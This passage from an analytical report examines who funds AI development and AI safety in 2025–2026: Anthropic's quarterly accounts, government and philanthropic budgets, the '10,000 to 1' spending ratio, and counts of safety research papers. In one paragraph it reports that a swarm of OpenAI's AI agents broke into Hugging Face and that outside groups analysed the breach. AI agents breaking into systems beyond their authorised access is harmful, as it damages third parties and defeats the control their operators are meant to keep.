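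Real arrangements come close to this. Amazon sells computing power to Anthropic and also bought $8 billion of its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As capefearadvisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a credit facility between them opens in stages as Amazon delivers the computing power it promised. Such investments are common. Corporate investors took part in 87.9% of US venture deals in AI by value, and cloud companies use their investments to secure long contracts, according to *资本即产能* (2026) from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. So these records show at most that each measure, taken alone, is in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

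### One laboratory's accounts

Anthropic's accounts show what some of this money buys. In October 2026, the company filed to sell shares to the public, and it soon added its unaudited third-quarter results, which Nolan (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
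| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

A year earlier, quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion. Customers are willing to pay for what Anthropic sells, as the first step of the neglect claim predicts.

The company mainly blames the operating loss on computing power that it rented at short notice, which costs much more than what it rents under long contracts. But it also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin in the table excludes these charges and the cost of paying staff in shares.

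The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it came from the convertible notes and reflects investors' higher valuation of Anthropic. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, so do the shares that the noteholders can claim, and accountants record the increase as a loss to the company even though no cash leaves it.

The spending commitments are a better reason for concern. Anthropic has promised to pay about $895.4 billion in coming years, mostly for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150–175 billion of expected computing payments. Covering the $895.4 billion would take 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit came to $146.6 billion, about a sixth of that amount.

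Anthropic doesn't have to pay all this at once, and it is growing quickly. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, a pace that would more than quadruple it in a year. But it had risen 144% the quarter before, and price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter growth by about $600 million. The company is well funded as long as customers keep buying much more each quarter, or investors believe they will.

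### Government money

Publicly recorded government spending is much smaller. US federal agencies awarded about $5.9 billion for AI in 2024 and $20.4 billion over the twelve years to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. At their latest pace, the four big cloud companies spend $20.4 billion in about nine days.

Most of the federal money in 2024 went to research grants, chiefly from the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation. Contracts and similar agreements were a much smaller category, and the Defense Department accounted for 74% of their $810 million total. Classified work would not appear in these data, so they probably understate spending in pursuit of military advantage.

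The US government also helps AI companies in ways that cost it little. Executive orders in 2025 opened federal land to data centers, sped up their permits, and offered diplomatic and financing support for exports of American AI. An investor may value a quick permit more than a grant, but the permit adds almost nothing to government spending totals.

The state plays a larger part in funding AI in China. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI companies in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. But Chinese government guidance funds also invest public money, to earn a return and to advance state priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In 2025, China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies. Comparisons of private investment alone therefore understate China's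 investment in AI.

The European Union plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centers, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Amazon budgets about that much for capital spending every two months. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe's wider goal of technological independence would cost €500 billion or more. Governments are therefore pursuing AI's economic and strategic gains, consistent with the neglect claim, although companies provide most of the money in the United States and Europe.

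### Benefits that the money leaves out

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over the next five years. Mills observes that the leading laboratories will have to earn a profit on this investment. That requirement favors products for businesses and well-off consumers. Some worthwhile uses will not attract investors even during a boom, because innovators keep only a small part of the value they create, as Nordhaus found.

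Public research is one area with an estimate of how much AI funding is needed. In 2021 a US national commission on AI recommended raising federal spending on non-defense AI research to $16 billion by fiscal year 2025. The government spent about $3.3 billion, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Stanford HAI's total for 2024 is higher, partly because it includes defense spending and purchases of AI. CSIS argues that companies underinvest in early research, and that public money encourages private research rather than replacing it.

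CSIS cites federal support for the first AI program in the 1950s and the first chatbot in the 1960s as evidence of results. Both are good examples of what public research can do, but they are also well-remembered successes. Neither these examples nor a commission's target shows what another billion dollars would achieve.

CSIS thinks companies neglect several kinds of research, including cybersecurity, privacy and interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs. All three partly serve to prevent harm, so people who want to fund neglected benefits might support the same laboratories as people who want to reduce neglected harms.

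Most families can't afford a private tutor, and an AI program that taught nearly as well would be worth a great deal to them. Public funding for such programs is modest. European governments signed AI contracts worth up to about $1.25 billion in 2024, and education bodies accounted for 13.7% of that, or roughly $170 million. These figures are spending ceilings, so actual payments could be lower. In the United States, a 2025 executive order on AI education directed agencies to use existing grant programs.

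Evidence about results is even scarcer than funding. A Stanford review found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI and learning could test cause and effect (Education Week, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*, 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. For a donor, buying a million tutoring subscriptions on this evidence would be a gamble. Funding a few good trials looks more sensible, since their results would be a public good.

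Poor countries have the clearest need and the least ability to pay. Amodei expects AI-driven medicine to reach them only with help from philanthropy and politics, and the pattern of public funding fits that expectation. The US health department awarded about $2.1 billion in AI grants in 2024, and European health bodies signed contracts worth up to about $170 million, but these agencies mainly serve their own populations. Computing capacity is just as uneven. By 2025, Stanford HAI counted 44 AI supercomputers with state backing in Europe and Central Asia, eight in Latin America and the Caribbean, three in the Middle East and North Africa, and two in South Asia. A country can benefit from AI without its own supercomputer because its clinics can rent computers abroad, but it needs money for the rent and staff who can tell when the software is wrong.

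All this supports the view that public-interest uses of AI are neglected much as its harms are. Defenders of the claim that AI's gains are well funded can reasonably reply that companies develop general models for customers who can pay, and everyone else then gets something similar at little or no cost. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that by early 2026 generative AI gave US consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid, up from $112 billion the year before. Most of these tools were free or nearly free. On this view, a donor who builds a special chatbot for nurses may find that a free general model does the job better the next year.

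The reply works best for people who already have a phone, a good connection and a widely spoken language. Stanford HAI found that countries' use of generative AI correlates strongly with income per person. Income isn't the whole explanation, since the United States ranked only 24th, with 28.3% of people using it. Even there, most people did not use it despite the low price. In education, a free general model may be the wrong product, because it will write the essay that the student was supposed to learn from writing.

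Little-spoken languages show how the two views can both be partly right. Suppose a voice assistant in a language with 200,000 speakers would earn $1.8 million over its lifetime. Collecting recordings costs $2 million, and building a speech model from scratch costs another $5 million. No company would build the assistant unless a donor covered the $5.2 million gap. Now suppose a general model cuts the cost of building the speech model to $0.5 million. The assistant would still lose money because the recordings still cost $2 million, but the gap would be only $0.7 million.

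In this invented case, the general model makes the donor's money go more than seven times as far, though it doesn't deliver the benefit by itself. If many real cases are like this, progress in commercial AI makes additional spending on neglected benefits more valuable.

### The fall in AI shares

Funding for AI's gains looked less assured in late 2026 than the neglect claim usually assumes. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors worried about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm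 elections would slow data center construction. After another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq was slightly below its November 5 level.

CB Insights' figures imply that private investment in AI fell from an average of $196 billion a quarter in the first half of the year to $103 billion in the third quarter. Most of that drop came from the timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's very large deals. Excluding those two companies, investment rose slightly, from about $88 billion a quarter to $93 billion.

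Lower share prices do less harm to the most valuable laboratories than to companies that borrow to build data centers. A laboratory worth $1 trillion that needs $50 billion must sell 5% of itself. If its value falls by a quarter, it must sell 6.7%, which is unwelcome but manageable for its owners. *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest data center builders, were yielding 15% in October, when its plans required something closer to 6%. On $10 billion of new debt, annual interest would be $1.5 billion at 15%, compared with $0.6 billion at 6%. Another builder, Firmus, withdrew its plan to list its shares.

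Financial trouble at the companies that build data centers could spread to the companies that use them, and the circular deals make this more likely. If an AI laboratory's sales fell short of expectations, a cloud supplier that had invested in it could lose both a customer and the value of its investment. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

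AI's gains are still well funded. Four quarters like the third would bring in more than $400 billion of private investment, well above Stanford HAI's figure for all of 2025. But that money depends on investors' expectations, and a crash would not redirect it to reducing AI's harms, since philanthropy for that work also depends partly on AI share prices. A crash would also weaken the case for leaving public-interest uses to general models. Investors have been helping to pay for free and cheap AI tools in the hope of later profits, and if they lose that hope, people who can't afford a subscription will probably lose access first.

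## Financial records of work to reduce harms

Philanthropists and governments spent roughly $650 million in 2025 on reducing AI's harms, mostly security harms. Private investors put about 500 times as much into AI companies that year. AI companies may have spent more on safety than philanthropists and governments combined, but they publish too little about their spending to confirm this.

These figures are less reliable than the ones for investment. Accounting rules define revenue and capital spending but not safety work. Funders' announcements also mix money already spent with multi-year pledges and forecasts, and adding these together makes the field look much better funded than it is.

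### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder. Its chief executive reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures (Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Most of that went to other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare. Its published grants for AI and closely related catastrophic risks came to about $400 million.

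Several smaller funders work on the same risks. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds academic research. Macroscopic Ventures, which gave around $30 million in 2025 according to the EA Forum, focuses on conflict, deliberate misuse of AI and the welfare of AI systems. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about 26% of OpenAI, is new to this work.

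| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Smaller funds | $19 million | $43 million |
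| Total | $554 million | $1.8 billion |

All of these figures are estimates from public information, and the forecasts are especially rough. The forecast for Longview is double the money it moved in the first half of the year. The forecast for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess at how much of its planned giving will go to AI risks.

Coefficient's forecast looks high. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), it was on track to give $2 billion to all causes in 2026. It has promised $1 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which mainly looks for cost-effective health programs in poor countries. If the other $1 billion went to AI, Coefficient would have nothing left for farm animals or scientific research. Some of the AI grants may pay out over several years, or the forecast may have been too optimistic.

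The total may count some dollars twice, since large funders also give to smaller ones. Adding up what recipients report would make the double counting worse. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, announced more than $30 million of commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a Georgetown University center that Coefficient helped found. A dollar that went from Coefficient to the center and on to FAR.AI could appear in three sets of records.

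One recent event suggests that some of this money bought something useful. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyze the breach. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Berger told Smith that such expertise would clearly not exist without philanthropy. He is not a neutral judge of his own grants, and one hand-picked success doesn't show what the average grant achieves. Still, OpenAI used a donor-funded group even though it could easily have afforded to build its own.

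Other foundations give more attention to economic and political harms. In October 2025 ten of them, including the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced a coalition called Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years. The coalition's priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. The pledge averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of Coefficient's annual grants.

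### Governments

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer, has about £66 million a year, or $88 million. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million to establish the American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Canada promised its own institute C$50 million over five years, which averages about US$7 million a year. Together the three have about $105 million a year.

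The institutes also fund outside researchers. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that joined a research coalition led by the British institute. Each gets C$165,000 for one year and might be funded for a second. The first-year total is C$660,000, so reaching the million in the title depends partly on extensions. The projects include work on estimating the probability of failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests, which is a public good because it would be useful to every developer.

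The European AI Office employs more than 125 people, but it both enforces the EU's AI law and promotes the use of AI in Europe. No published figures separate the two, so the $105 million does not include the office.

The larger omission is spending on general protection. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had a budget of about $3 billion in 2024, and much of its work would help against AI-assisted attacks as well as ordinary ones. Disease surveillance, consumer protection and unemployment insurance also help people whether or not AI causes the harm. Most of this spending would exist without AI, so counting all of it as work on AI's harms would be too generous, but counting only programmes with "AI" in their names leaves out protection that people already have.

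Governments may also have trouble spending the money well. Berger says their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. He thinks philanthropy could help train people whom regulators could later hire, in which case private and public spending would complement each other. But regulators could also lose their best people to the nonprofits that philanthropists fund.

### What companies disclose

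No leading AI developer publishes an annual safety budget. The best indication of the size of one is Amodei's statement that classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users for some of Anthropic's models. As an invented example, suppose a company of roughly Anthropic's size spends $4 billion a quarter on answering users, including 5% on such classifiers. The classifiers would cost $800 million a year, more than all the philanthropic grants for AI safety in 2025. Leaving companies out could therefore badly understate total spending on AI safety.

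An auditor with full access to a company's accounts would still have trouble deciding what to count as safety spending. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and then became a standard way to make chatbots pleasant and useful. Its cost today could reasonably appear under safety, product development or both. As the economic theory suggests, companies have a reason to fund the safety work that customers value, so a large safety budget might include little that protects other people.

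Staff numbers are also incomplete, and outsiders often learn them from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. That count left out people working on present-day misuse and those who had moved to other teams, so it can support a claim that OpenAI had cut one kind of safety work, but not that it had halved its safety work overall.

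The clearest promise came in July 2023, when OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it would give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. The promise did not cover chips that OpenAI acquired later, though many people remember it as a fifth of all the company's computing power. If OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in 2023, kept 20 for the team and doubled its total capacity every year, it would have 800 units in the fourth year, and the team's share would be 2.5%.

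OpenAI appears not to have kept even the narrower promise. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The pledge had no published schedule or outside auditor, so outsiders couldn't have noticed the shortfall until staff complained.

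Some people want regulators to set such shares. Gan discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. Transparency matters because a company could otherwise meet the minimum by relabeling a project, without changing what its researchers do.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. The indicators include how companies assess risks, what harm their current products do, and whether they have a plan for controlling much more powerful systems. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five did worse, and no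 company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

Google DeepMind objected to an earlier edition, telling the Guardian that its safety work went well beyond what the index captured. The objection is partly fair, because a company can raise its grade by publishing a policy it already follows, and one that spends heavily in private may score badly. The institute's campaigning also gives companies grounds to question its choice of indicators, though outside experts assign the grades. The index is better evidence of companies' openness and plans than of how much they spend.

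### The spending ratio and "10,000 to 1"

Campaigners often say that the world spends 10,000 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. The figure is usually credited to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In the version that circulates online, companies spend more than $100 billion on building artificial general intelligence, while the public sector spends about $10 million on safety research.

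The comparison sets private development against public safety research. It leaves out philanthropy, which is larger than public funding, and companies' own safety spending. People who repeat the ratio tend to drop the words "public sector", which turns it into a false claim about all safety spending. A machine-written wiki page, *Safety Research & Resources*, gives the 10,000 to 1 ratio but also estimates total safety funding at $250–400 million a year. Against $100 billion, that is a ratio of between 250 to 1 and 400 to 1. Another page of the same wiki, *Safety Spending at Scale*, uses 100 to 1. Neither page is good evidence for any ratio.

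The ratio can be recalculated with figures for 2025.

| Development | Work to reduce harms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All corporate investment in AI ($581.7 billion) | The three government institutes ($105 million) | 5,500 to 1 |
| All corporate investment in AI | Philanthropy ($554 million) | 1,050 to 1 |
| Private investment in AI ($344.7 billion) | Philanthropy and the institutes ($659 million) | 520 to 1 |
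| Private investment in AI | The same, plus a cybersecurity agency the size of CISA ($3 billion) | 94 to 1 |
| Private investment in AI | Philanthropy, the institutes and an assumed 2% of private investment | 46 to 1 |

The first row uses roughly the original definition, and by that definition the original figure of 5,500 is at least the right order of magnitude. But changing the definition moves the ratio by a factor of more than 100. The last row depends on a guess about companies. If that guess were 5% instead of 2%, the ratio would be 19 to 1.

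I would use 500 to 1 for the money that people can trace, and say in the same breath that it excludes companies.

The ratio may not be getting worse. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, philanthropic funding for AI safety will have more than tripled in a year. AI companies raised 2.8 times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, so philanthropy would have roughly kept pace. This conclusion depends heavily on Coefficient's doubtful $1 billion.

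Jones's model allows a rough comparison of spending with the severity of the harm, which none of these ratios provides. In about 65% of its runs, the best amount to spend on reducing extinction risk was at least 1% of GDP, or about $290 billion a year for the United States. Traceable spending worldwide was $659 million, or 0.002% of US GDP. Adding the assumed 2% from companies would raise it only to 0.03%. If money can reduce the risk about as well as Jones assumes, catastrophic risk is neglected on any definition of spending.

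### The charge that fear of AI is well funded

Some critics think this work gets too much money. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies the groups that warn of AI catastrophe, published a map in October 2026 that traces $2.879 billion in funding for work on existential risk. About 71% of it, or $2 billion, comes from Coefficient Giving.

Her total mixes past grants with sums that funders expect to give, so it is neither an annual budget nor a record of money spent. Applying the same method to the table of funders would combine the $554 million of 2025 with the $1.8 billion forecast for 2026, giving $2.3 billion, more than three quarters of which is a forecast. The total on such a map can grow quickly just because a funder announces a plan. The map is more useful for showing how concentrated the funding is. If one foundation provides 71% of the money, many organizations could close if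 a few of its staff change their minds, and people who disagree with its priorities have few other places to apply.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used an earlier version of Weiss-Blatt's research to make a stronger charge, that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). Weiss-Blatt had documented hundreds of groups that wanted strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and put the donors' total at more than $1 billion. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, rejected the charge.

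Sacks is partly right. A few donors do pay for much of the research and advocacy on catastrophic risk, and Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that political committees favoring AI safety had become a major source of money in the 2026 midterm elections. But the $1 billion paid for studying risks as well as for warning people about them. Such a total could include both Redwood's analysis of the Hugging Face breach and an advertisement calling for a ban, though only the advertisement is an attempt to change public opinion.

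Other critics say AI executives talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to win regulations that keep out smaller rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that AI experts with no company ties are just as worried. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. His second point is stronger because these leaders had no products to promote at the time, but it doesn't settle whether companies now find the warnings convenient.

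Alexander's first point also partly answers Sacks, although some independent experts receive grants from the donors on Weiss-Blatt's map. A better test is which harms people fear. If philanthropy had manufactured the public's distrust, people should worry most about the harms that philanthropists spend the most to publicize.

### Which harms receive the money

The traceable money is very unevenly divided between the four kinds of harm.

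| Kind of harm | Traceable money | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Most of the $659 million from philanthropy and government institutes in 2025 | Company spending; general cybersecurity and pandemic prevention |
| Economic | Part of Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year; small company research grants | Unemployment insurance, retraining and ordinary labor economics |
| Political | Part of the same $100 million | General work on elections, privacy and the press |
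| Social | Part of the OpenAI Foundation's programme; up to $2 million from OpenAI for research on mental health | Companies' work on protecting users; enforcement of discrimination and consumer law |

Nobody publishes how the security money is divided between loss of control and biological risk. Many grants serve both, since a test of whether a model obeys its instructions also bears on whether it will refuse to help make a weapon. The $400 million excludes most of Coefficient's separate biosecurity fund. Better masks and air filters protect people from a pathogen whether or not AI helped to design it, so the money protecting people from AI-assisted pandemics is certainly more than the AI grants alone.

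There is no total for spending to reduce economic and political harms. If Humanity AI divided its money evenly among its five priorities, work and democracy would each get $20 million a year. Philanthropists gave about 28 times as much to AI safety in 2025. Anthropic's Economic Futures Program also pays for research on jobs, typically in grants of $10,000 to $50,000. These small grants fit the prediction that developers would put the least effort into economic harms, but they are too little evidence to confirm it.

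Asked why Coefficient doesn't spend more on American democracy, Berger told Smith that it was "not as neglected", because many other people and institutions already support it. The claim that AI's harms are neglected relies on the same reasoning, but here it counts against spending more on one of those harms, concentrated power. The reasoning is sensible for voter registration or local newspapers, which have long had funders, but less convincing for a question such as who should control an AI system that could do the work of a government department, since general democracy funding may contain almost nothing for that. A donor would need to know what the existing groups work on, and no public record shows it.

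Spending on users' wellbeing is even harder to assess. OpenAI's $2 million for outside research on mental health is tiny compared with its revenue, but it also pays engineers to change how its chatbot responds to people in distress. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effect on young people. Its $250 million forecast includes no separate figure for the work on young people.

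Donors who accept the neglect claim could use the same records to reach different decisions. One who thinks loss of control could kill everyone may still find $659 million far too little, while one who compares dollars across the four kinds of harm would look first at jobs and concentrated power. Either donor still has to find a project that works. A few million dollars of research might be enough to answer the important questions about job losses, but a remedy such as higher unemployment benefits would cost more than any foundation has.

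### The dependence on AI wealth

Much more money may be coming. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) estimates that AI is about to create $370 billion in new philanthropic wealth. The two main sources in her estimate are the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, worth about $220 billion in May 2026, and Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

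Berger uses this estimate to project that American philanthropy would gain about $40 billion a year if donors spend 10% of their assets annually. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of all US charitable giving, and it would be spread across all causes. If 5% of it went to reducing AI's harms, that work would receive $2 billion a year, about as much as the optimistic forecast for 2026.

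The amount given each year depends heavily on the spending rate. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger calls 10% "not a crazy assumption" but warns that the range of outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replies that in earlier waves of wealth even rich people gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year. On $370 billion, 1.5% would be $5.6 billion, and the 5% that a private foundation must pay out would be $18.5 billion. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* gives the top of Ransohoff's range as $100 billion.

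Reich worries most about donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger points out that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answers that some accounts still sit untouched for a lifetime, and that busy young employees will be tempted to postpone their decisions. He also says the projection could be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to save their donations for later.

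All this depends on the share prices of two companies. Stan (2026) observes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies being scrutinized. Anthropic has since listed its shares, but that only lets donors sell at the market price.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks funders to consider a fall of about 80% in the value of the leading laboratories within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance of this at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Such a fall would cut Ransohoff's $370 billion to $74 billion, and spending 10% of the total would then provide $7.4 billion instead of $37 billion. Chen suspects that established donors such as Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures, are also heavily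 exposed to AI. If so, having several funders would offer less protection against such a fall than it seems to.

Another commenter suggests that a crash might matter less than it appears, because safety funding would be less useful if AI had stalled. This is plausible for loss of control over future systems but wrong for harms from existing models. Criminals could still clone voices after a crash, and a company in financial trouble might lay off the staff who try to stop them. A funder worried about present harms should probably sell some AI shares and keep the proceeds in low-risk investments.

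Wealth from AI also creates conflicts of interest. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on its projects, including its rating method. The newsletter concedes that SaferAI's ratings don't look merely friendly, since it has downgraded companies, but objects that no regulator requires SaferAI to disclose such ties. Macroscopic Ventures also invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds. The OpenAI Foundation is in the most awkward position, because a grant that led to expensive new rules for OpenAI could reduce the value of the foundation's endowment by far more than the grant cost.

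These ties don't necessarily make donors timid. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could hurt his investments. Still, an applicant who wants to study whether Anthropic should exist might reasonably be unsure which funders to approach. Berger says that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but Smith describes it as a favorite of Anthropic's executives, and their donations could become a large part of its budget.

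Public money would avoid this conflict. The UK institute's $88 million doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price, and its staff don't need a donor's approval to criticize a company. But $88 million is only about a fifth of what Coefficient gave for AI safety in 2025, and a government that hopes AI companies will invest in its country also has reasons to be lenient with them.

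## Counts of research papers on AI's harms

In 2019 the leading machine learning conferences accepted almost no papers on AI safety, but by 2026 such papers made up several percent of those accepted. Estimates of safety's share of AI research vary from 2% to 12%, mainly because the people who count papers cover different years and define safety differently. The papers are also spread very unevenly across topics, with hundreds on discrimination and the inner workings of models but very few on dependence on chatbots.

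Papers are easier to count than safety budgets because conference programs are public. But a count gives a student's first experiment the same weight as a major discovery, and it leaves out research that companies decide not to publish.

### How a paper count works

A count of safety papers takes four steps:

1. Choose a corpus, meaning the collection of papers to search. Its size becomes the denominator of the share.
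2. Define safety, and decide what to do with borderline topics such as privacy or factual errors.
3. Classify each paper, usually from its title and abstract. A keyword search is cheap but crude, because "alignment" can also mean lining up two images. A language model can take account of context, but it may apply the definition inconsistently.
4. Check for errors by having people or a second model classify a sample again.

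Because safety papers are rare, even small classification errors can greatly distort their measured share. Suppose a share π of papers concern safety, and a classifier correctly counts a share r of those and wrongly counts a share f of the others. The measured share is then πr + (1 − π)f. If π is 2%, r is 90% and f is 2%, the measured share is 3.8%, almost double the true share, even though the classifier is right about nearly 98% of papers. If the error rates stay the same from year to year, they distort the level more than the trend.

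In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) published unusually detailed checks. They collected 69,290 papers presented from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They used a DeepSeek model to sort the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else, keeping any uncertain cases. A second pass with a longer prompt confirmed 6,408 of the 8,374 safety and ethics candidates.

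Silva and Oduro then had a model from another family repeat both passes on samples. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop a paper 98% of the time. They agreed on whether safety or ethics was one of a paper's main goals 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. One of the researchers read the papers behind all 131 disagreements and agreed with the original labels in 96 cases. This is reassuring, but the check can't reveal papers that both models got wrong, and nobody checked the researcher's judgment.

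### Shares from 2% to 12%

The lowest share comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 between 2018 and 2023, still about 2%. Safety research roughly quadrupled over those years, but AI research as a whole also grew, and pooling six years hides much of the recent rise.

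ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extended the data to 2024. The country tables in this newest edition imply that about 3% of AI articles concern safety, though ETO doesn't state the share itself. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the total, so there were about 56,000 in all. The same calculation for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles. Some of the increase may come from changes that ETO made to its database.

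Safety made up 4.5% of AI articles with American authors and 1.5% of those with Chinese authors, although Chinese safety research was growing much faster. ETO covers only articles with English titles and abstracts, so these figures exclude work that appeared only in Chinese.

Counts of papers at the leading conferences show a steeper rise. One count covered all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, from 2019 to 2026. A DeepSeek model read each title and abstract and classified 9 papers (0.3%) as safety research in 2019 and 999 (8.3%) in 2026, even though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. Silva and Oduro found a similar rise across their ten conferences, from 34 papers (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025.

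Two other studies put safety's share of papers at about 12%. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the same three conferences and at the main language-processing conferences. Safety accounted for about 9% of papers in 2022 and 12% in 2025. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked only at generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). They classified 1,178 of 9,439 papers from five leading companies and six American universities as research on safety and reliability.

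| Count | Papers searched | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2018–2023 | AI articles in English | Making AI work as intended with few side effects, including robustness and bias | About 2% |
| ETO, 2019–2024 | The same | The same | About 3% |
| Three conferences, 2026 | ICLR and ICML | Understanding and controlling advanced AI, and preventing its misuse | 8.3% |
| Silva and Oduro, 2025 | Ten conferences, including three on ethics | Much the same | 6.4% |
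| Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2025 | Machine learning and language-processing conferences | Papers with words such as "harm", "risk", "toxic" or "fairness" | About 12% |
| Strauss and colleagues, January 2020–March 2025 | Generative AI papers from eleven institutions | Reducing harm or improving reliability, before or after release | 12.5% |

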